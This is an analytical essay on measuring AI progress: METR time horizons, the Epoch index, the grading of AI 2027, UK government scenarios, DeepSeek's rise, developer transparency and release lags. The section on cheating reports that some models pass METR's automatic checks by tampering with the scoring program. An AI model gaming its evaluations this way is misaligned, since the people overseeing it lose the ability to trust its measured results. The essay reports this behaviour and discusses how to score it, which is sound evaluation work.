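A two-hour horizon means that a model has about an even chance, on average, of completing tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

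Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It has not measured a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

### One set of results, several growth rates

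METR (2026) calculated doubling times for three periods, on its original tasks and on the larger set that it introduced that January:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
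| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The last column is a simple extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. It gives the month in which the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month. The date moves by almost a year and a half depending on whether the line starts in 2019 or 2024. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, sensibly extends one line from 2019 and another from 2023. It also redraws the lines 10,000 times with different samples of models, but the resulting range excludes uncertainty about METR's tasks.

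An analyst can favor the recent data on the grounds that in 2024 developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. But the faster rate is based on few models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* adds that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

Changing the tasks also changed the result. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly because some had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, although neither model had changed. The trend line for models since 2023 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better and come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer,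 so the lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A decrease makes sense because, for a model that completes most of the tasks, a curve that is too flat overestimates the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

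Cheating raises a similar problem. Some models pass the automatic check without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program, and METR has people review suspicious runs. Suppose that the invented model above makes 100 attempts at 4.3-hour tasks, with 50 honest successes, 17 cheats and 33 failures. Its horizon is 4.3 hours if the analyst counts the cheats as failures. If it cheats about as often on tasks of other lengths, the horizon is about 6.9 hours when the analyst discards the cheats and 9.7 hours when they count as successes. METR got three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating.

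Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. When they estimated difficulty from the data instead, it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and roughly 40% of the doublings between it and Claude Opus 4.5 fall below 30 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2024 was therefore probably easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, though.

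Past data also can't show what shape the curve will take. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a research note from METR (2026) finds merit in the argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Forecasts that assume this depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends upward, and there is little data on that.

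### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so that it can keep going when one of them becomes too easy. Epoch AI uses 41 at present. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the statistics, which resemble those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

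C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

An invented example shows how this links separate tests. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks and model X's capability is fixed at 140 points. X scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, which puts their difficulties at 118 and 154. Model W has taken only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 118. Model Y has taken only the hard one and scores 60%, so its capability is 158. Y is therefore 40 points ahead of W, even though they share no test. This comparison depends entirely on X, and it would fail if X had scored 0% or 100% on either benchmark.

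Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By this rule, a rise of 14 to 15 points a year is nearly three doublings, or one about every four months, which is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring but weaker than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

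Because the index covers many subjects, one odd benchmark affects it less than it would affect a trend based on a single test. However, an official can't picture a score of 160 the way they can picture a four-hour task. A single number also hides differences in what models are good at.

### Ceilings, leaked answers and real work

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was nearly solved within 14 months. The best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported. Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not from exactly the same test. The benchmark can no longer distinguish a model slightly better than Astra from one that is far better.

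METR's scale has no fixed maximum, but METR can run out of tasks hard enough to test a model. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's rate since 2023. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

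METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models with such measurements from its trend lines. This is prudent, but it leaves out the newest and strongest models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update as evidence from public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

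Contamination is harder to detect than a ceiling on scores. If the answers to a benchmark are online, a developer may accidentally include them in the training data, and the model can then repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because it consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed in public code. METR keeps many of its tasks private and, when testing models with public weights, looks for a hosting company that will not retain the tasks.

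Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress may be slower elsewhere. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. That seems too harsh for comparisons between models tested on the same tasks, but it is a good reason not to take the graph's hours literally.

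Developers have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

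Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons he derives from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. After a tenfold adjustment, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times as long.

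He also finds that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, but this depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting a rough logistic curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, perhaps because unclear instructions and broken tools cause some tasks of any length to fail.

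Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the institute. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for an employee.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model faster. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models tested had horizons between zero and $3,300. Such a test doesn't run out of questions, but training will become harder to speed up as the easy gains disappear.

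### How the "AI 2027" scenario has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, extended several trends at once and described month by month where they might lead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, compares the numbers for 2025 with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

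| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, although the graders are very unsure about the largest training run. They judged the speed-up of AI research to be well behind schedule. One of them explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025.

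METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's well-known original graph, which contained an error. People who remember that graph will therefore think progress was slow, even though it was about on schedule according to the model.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging within each category, such as revenue or compute, and then combining the categories gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The paper favors the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which it treats as less informative than direct signs of capability. This choice is reasonable, and it makes the forecast look worse than the direct average would.

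At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030. But a few months of data can't show whether the later, stranger parts of the scenario will happen at all. One of the scenario's next checkpoints is an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, far beyond what METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks can measure.

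### Most of the points are released models

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR considers the estimate reliable enough. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The chart also dates each model by its release. If developers always waited equally long before releasing a model, the trend line would have the right slope, but every point on it would be too late by the length of that wait.

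If the delay changes, the slope will be wrong too. A 2026 METR investigation inside Anthropic gives some idea of the effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the increase to new, unreleased models.

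The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts three internal models that are better than any public model. An outside analyst who fitted a trend line that October would have had no data on them.

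## Government reports on AI trends and how they are used

Ministers usually learn about evidence such as METR's trend lines and crowd forecasts from official reports, whose writers choose which evidence to include and how to express the uncertainty. The UK government prefers scenarios, contrasting descriptions of the future that it does not present as predictions. It has written two sets about AI in 2030 using similar methods, so comparing them shows how official expectations have changed.

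### The UK's two sets of scenarios

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a quick exercise that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) ran for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The text is dated January 2024, but GO-Science published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are important and hard to predict: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

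They defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five, giving 32 (2⁵) combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. This is a sensible way to choose material for a workshop, but it does not select the most likely futures.

The replacement, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, appeared in June 2026. The office kept the five uncertainties and added a sixth by separating effects on jobs from adoption. The report lists 16 outside advisers, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the only one from a developer of frontier models. The evidence it cites is public: research papers, company announcements, news reports and trackers such as Epoch AI. Progress slows in two of the five new scenarios ("Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"), continues in two ("Augmented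 Growth" and "Transformation Economy") and accelerates sharply in one ("Take-Off").

| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capability in 2030 | Responds to prompts, with human oversight | Automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones |
| Highest capability in 2030 | "Initial AGI" that acts without human input | Outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
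| Runaway self-improvement | An unlikely "wildcard" | Part of Take-Off |
| When text for training may run out | As early as 2026 | Before 2030 |
| Leading developers named | American companies and Google DeepMind | Also DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, all Chinese |

The whole range of AI capability in GO-Science's scenarios has moved up since 2023. That year, GO-Science tested plans against a shock in which an AI improves itself until it surpasses everyone at everything. In 2026, something close to that is one of its five main scenarios.

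This shift is easy to miss because GO-Science rates each scenario from 1 to 5 and has redefined the scale. "Open Frontier", the successor to the 2023 scenario "AI Wild West", scores 1 for capability, down from 3. Yet its AI systems write nearly all software, while those in "AI Wild West" were mainly good at producing convincing text, video and cloned voices. The scoring is also inconsistent for "Slow Burn", which has a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

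### What events have overtaken

The lowest of the 2023 scenarios, "AI Disappoints", has so far proved the least accurate. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and few organisations manage to use semi-autonomous agents. By June 2026, GO-Science wrote that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain domains. The scenario was meant to mark the bottom of the range until 2030, but AI passed it in less than three years. Most forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress.

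For each 2023 scenario, GO-Science also listed "key turning points in 2025", which can now be compared with events:

- In one scenario, a conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips. No such disruption occurred in 2025.
- In another, a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow, specialised systems. Developers kept building general ones.
- In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a breakthrough in model design ends doubts about further progress. The nearest real event was the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering, which came mostly from a change in training.
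- In "AI Wild West", cheap and capable AI services from authoritarian states reach the world market, and some people in Britain use them while others stay wary. That is a good description of what happened with the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The partial and full successes come from different scenarios, so a minister could not have used the list to tell which one was unfolding. The 2026 edition has an annex explaining how the scores changed, but it does not include a check of these turning points.

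The new edition gives inconsistent growth rates for METR's 50% time horizon. In the introduction, GO-Science writes that the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, about one every three months. An annex gives the doubling time as roughly seven months, the figure from METR's 2025 paper. At that rate, four minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes over the same period.

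In the two scenarios labelled "continued progress", AI completes tasks that take a person a month or longer by 2030. METR's trend lines reach that length in 2027 or 2028. GO-Science explains that METR's tasks are tidier than most work and that its own scenarios do not extrapolate any single benchmark. This caution is reasonable, but it makes "continued progress" slower than the measured trend, and a planner could mistake the scenarios for the trend itself.

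### Scenarios without probabilities

GO-Science does not estimate how likely any scenario is, for good reasons. The future may mix several scenarios, so they are not rival outcomes whose probabilities would add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test policies against them, but the actual future will include government action.

In its key findings, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) forecasts that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will continue to dominate the frontier. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%. GO-Science does not define the word, so one reader may take it to mean 55% and another 90%.

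If a report gives no probabilities, the departments that use it have to supply their own. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its plans, and GO-Science presents this as a model for others. The department assumed high AI capability and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". In effect, it judged a slowdown too unlikely to plan for. That may prove correct, but such a major choice should come with an explicit probability that others can challenge.

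### International reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, resembles a literature review. More than 100 experts assessed published research for over 30 governments and international bodies. They report some forecasts by others but do not give their own probabilities for how AI will develop. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

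Writing for the International AI Safety Report 2025 finished on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about o3 before publication. The report could cover this model only because OpenAI had chosen to announce it. The report also warns that developers keep a good deal of information about their models private.

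The 2026 edition reported that AI agents reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Four months later, the UK scenarios put the figure at 12 hours. A newer model explains part of the difference. The rest is probably due to the success rate, since "reliably" suggests METR's 80% horizon and the UK figure is for a 50% success rate. Policymakers who compared the two figures without knowing this would greatly overestimate the progress made in those four months.

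The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible and gives no probabilities. It bases them on published evidence, expert views and its own indicators, which rate AI on five levels in areas such as language and robotics. Although the UK had reason to raise its minimum after its "AI Disappoints" scenario failed, its 2026 scenarios don't include a stall, because even their lowest score means systems substantially more capable than today's.

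*Science and Technology Trends 2025–2045* (2025), from NATO's research organisation, has the longest time horizon of these reports. It describes six broad trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology, but doesn't give probabilities. It draws on published work and the organisation's network of scientists. Earlier editions came out in 2020 and 2023. A 20-year outlook published every two or three years is more useful for planning warships than for tracking AI models.

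Neither the OECD nor NATO is well placed to assess internal models publicly, because the OECD's ratings depend on published results and NATO has to leave out whatever its members classify. Like the US Army's sources, these reports also draw on one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. For example, the UK scenarios cite the *International AI Safety Report*, whose experts worked with the OECD on scenarios for 2030.

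### What officials do with forecasts

The best account of how government offices use technology forecasting is ten years old. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (2016), by Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, describes interviews at 11 US offices, from the CIA's science directorate to the National Institutes of Health. The interviews were meant to show IARPA how officials might use tools such as its FUSE software.

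Officials said in interviews that they needed help keeping up with developments more urgently than they needed forecasts. Analysts had too much to read, and some technologies changed faster than they could follow, so offices responsible for emerging technology often concentrated on technology that was already available. Many interviewees distrusted automated tools and insisted that an analyst should interpret the output before a decision-maker saw it.

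The offices' needs depended on the decisions they had to make:

- **Up to five years ahead:** offices that respond to threats or control exports wanted to know about technologies close to use.
- **Five to 20 years ahead:** research funders wanted to know which fields and scientists to support.
- **Twenty to 30 years ahead:** the Energy Information Administration made projections that others could use when planning power plants and similar investments.

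Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found no case in which a decision-maker worked closely with a forecasting tool. One person collected the data and ran the forecast, an analyst often interpreted it, and one or two levels of managers then combined it with other information. A caveat such as "at a 50% success rate" could be dropped at any of these steps.

The interviews cover a small number of offices, which the team chose for variety and IARPA saw as potential customers. They also predate language models that can summarise a hundred papers in minutes, so the need for summaries is probably easier to meet now. But better software alone won't narrow the gap between forecast and decision, which comes from how offices are organised.

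Newer evidence mostly shows that people read such reports. GO-Science writes that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. In May 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*, but this doesn't show whether he did anything differently as a result.

The link between a report and a decision is easier to trace in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended more disclosure by developers and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener amended a new bill to follow several of the recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The report was policy advice rather than a forecast, and Newsom had asked for it, which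 may be why it had more effect than a general outlook.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows which scenario is unfolding. Officials in the 2016 interviews similarly wanted an alert when an indicator passes a set threshold. GO-Science tells policymakers to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards, but it does not answer that question for them.

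A useful signpost has a threshold, a date and a named source, and it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. These two are illustrations and do not come from any government:

- **Task length:** by 30 June 2029, an independent tester publishes a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours, using tasks on which it has timed people. A "yes" points to continued or faster progress and a "no" to a slowdown.
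- **Open-weight lag:** on 31 December 2027, the best open-weight model (one whose trained numbers anyone can download) scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best closed model released by 30 September 2027. A "yes" points to "Open Frontier". If the open model is still behind the best closed model of December 2026, that points to "Transformation Economy".

The task-length signpost has a late date because progress in the UK's slow scenarios slows only after 2028. Until then, those scenarios look too much like the others for any capability test to distinguish them. The signpost also needs a third answer, "not measured", because METR already calls its results above 16 hours unreliable. Without a longer test, a "no" might only mean that nobody could check.

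The lag signpost can give an earlier answer. GO-Science puts the lag at about three months now and around 18 months in the "Transformation Economy" scenario. In the "Open Frontier" scenario, attackers use freely available models, so a government could decide now to release money for cyber defence if the answer is "yes". In "Transformation Economy", Britain depends on two American companies, so the government could treat a long lag as the signal to negotiate over access.

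Bayes' rule shows how much a signpost should change an analyst's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(signpost | scenario A) / P(signpost | scenario B)

An analyst who considers only these two scenarios might start with even odds and give a short lag a probability of 80% in "Open Frontier" and 10% in "Transformation Economy". Seeing a short lag would then change the odds to 8 to 1 in favor of "Open Frontier", a probability of 89%. But the index covers models that outsiders can test. If the leading companies kept their best models for internal use, open models would appear to catch up while the real gap grew. Raising the 10% to 40% to allow for this lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

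The problem would be worst in "Take-Off", the only UK scenario with a long delay before public release. The public in that scenario uses systems about six months behind the frontier, so signposts based on released models would change too slowly when time matters most.

### DeepSeek: public but little heeded

The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, on 27 January 2025. Investors feared that DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund, could build leading models cheaply and with fewer chips. DeepSeek had been publishing its methods for more than a year.

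| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Paper on DeepSeek LLM, its first large general model |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath paper, with a reinforcement learning method it later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, cheap enough to start a price war in China |
| 20 November 2024 | Preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, followed by a paper that puts its final training run at $5.6 million |
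| 20 January 2025 | R1, an open-weight reasoning model |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

Several people had drawn attention to DeepSeek. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis discussed its V2 model in May 2024, and the *Financial Times* profiled the company that June. In November, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng. When V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly noted its small training budget.

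The $5.6 million figure that alarmed investors had already been public for a month. It also covered less than many of them thought, because the V3 paper excludes earlier research and experiments from it. GO-Science has since written that DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 "trained at a fraction of the cost of Western competitors", which combines the release of R1 with the cost published for V3.

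Public sources were enough to anticipate DeepSeek's rise, but singling it out in advance was harder than it looks now. Alibaba, Zhipu and 01.AI also released strong Chinese models in 2024, and 01.AI soon stopped training the largest models. Government analysts may have written warnings that remain classified. The turning point in "AI Wild West" shows that British officials had imagined such an event by January 2024, but they had not set a threshold for it or said who should watch for it.

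A lag signpost would have helped a little. V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was seven months old. R1 was close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests, about four months after o1's preview and less than seven weeks after its full release. A threshold of four to five months would have triggered a warning when R1 was released on 20 January, a week before the market fell. The preview of R1-Lite could have triggered the warning two months earlier, but DeepSeek had not released that model's weights, so a strict definition of "open-weight" would have excluded it.

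## What developers withhold and how far public evidence lags

Outsiders could have followed DeepSeek's rise because the company published its training methods and the cost of one training run, and eventually released its models. The leading American developers publish much less. An analyst using open sources needs to identify what kind of information is missing, because an unpublished method leads to a different mistake from an unpublished test result or an unreleased model.

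### What each omission hides

Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their own language models on it. In 2025 a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays the remark and the newspaper's main finding, a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

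All these accounts come from one investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Interviews can't establish what share of DeepMind's papers the embargo delayed.

Developers have a commercial reason for such rules, since a rival can copy a published method within weeks. They can also have a safety reason, if a paper explains how to make models better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. When developers withhold a method, outsiders see a better model without knowing whether it reflects a one-time improvement or a method that will keep producing gains.

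OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits most details of the model's size, training data and training compute, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. A compute figure would help rivals estimate a developer's costs, and a list of training data may invite copyright lawsuits. The safety argument for withholding the compute figure seems weaker, because a total in FLOP doesn't tell anyone how to build the model.

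Forecasters need to know how much compute a developer used to judge what further progress will require. When a new model scores far higher than its predecessor, the developer may have used ten times as much compute. In that case, the next gain of that size may need another tenfold increase, and chips and electricity may run short. If the developer instead used the same compute and a better method, the next gain could need little extra compute.

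Developers publish many test results, but they choose which ones. A developer whose model beats its predecessor on six tests out of ten can publish only those six, and outsiders will see only improvement. Safety is a better reason to withhold some results. Detailed results on biological weapons, for example, could show an attacker which steps a model can help with. Withholding these results makes the model look less capable than it is.

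Finally, a developer can withhold the model itself. It may want the model for its own research, lack the chips to serve millions of customers, or fear that rivals will train their own models on the model's answers. It may also have found that the model is dangerous or does not reliably follow instructions.

Outsiders can partly make up for the other omissions, but they can do much less about a model they cannot use. If a released model's test scores are missing, they can test it themselves. They can often estimate compute, and a rival sometimes rediscovers a withheld method.

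### Measuring openness

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which people build products) on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies and the flagship model of each.

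The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each that it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two team members separately scored every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then object or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

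The final average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The fall in scores since 2024 is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became, because the team rewrote the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter. The sample of companies also changed, and half as many submitted reports as in 2024, when many had published new information specifically for the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria but still presents the result as a decline. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost 14, six and five points respectively, an average of about eight, roughly half the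 drop in the overall average.

Some developers also disclosed less than they had before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the three top scorers, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

The scores for individual topics are more useful to someone tracking AI capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators on resources, which include training compute. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't rule out that high scores are partly due to leaked answers. Companies that release their models' weights can still withhold other information. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models, but their average score was only 30.

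The total score weights every indicator equally, so disclosing a bug bounty earns as much as disclosing the amount of training compute. The score also reveals very little about internal models. The closest indicator covers a roadmap of upcoming models and features, so a developer could lose that one point and still score 99 without mentioning an internal model far better than its flagship.

Some information that seems to be missing is only hard to find. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed for 13 indicators per company, while the humans found more for eight. It did best on information scattered over many web pages and worst on long technical documents. It also returned irrelevant material, which experts had to remove.

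Measuring openness by counting a developer's papers would miss a steady embargo. Suppose a laboratory that writes 20 papers a month starts holding each one for six months. It publishes nothing for six months, then returns to 20 papers a month. The count looks normal again, although each paper now comes out six months later than it would have before the embargo.

### How long models wait for release

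A release lag is the time between when a capability first exists inside a developer and when a released model has it. Outsiders usually know the lag's end date, but for its start they often have only the first public sign that the model existed, so they can calculate only a minimum lag.

| Model | Existed by | Release | Lag | Known or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | March 2023 | About 7 months | Known |
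| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when METR tested an early version | April 2026, to selected organisations | Probably a month or more | Dates known, lag inferred |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, when OpenAI warned about its hacking ability | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Minimum known |
| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result | Not by 6 October 2026 | Unknown | Existence known |
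| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced its decision to shelve it | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026 | At least 50 days | Inferred |

GPT-4 is the clearest case because OpenAI published both when the model finished training (August 2022) and when it was released (March 2023). OpenAI spent much of the time in between testing and adjusting the model, so the released version differed somewhat from the one that existed in August.

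Public evidence can also lag behind access to a model. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March but did not add it to its public chart until 8 May, so readers of the chart had to wait for METR as well as for Anthropic.

Ruberry (2026) reports when the model's release began in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI had already tested the model for hacking ability before its August warning, so it must have had the model for some time by then. The true lag is therefore longer than 27 days, but the public dates don't establish by how much.

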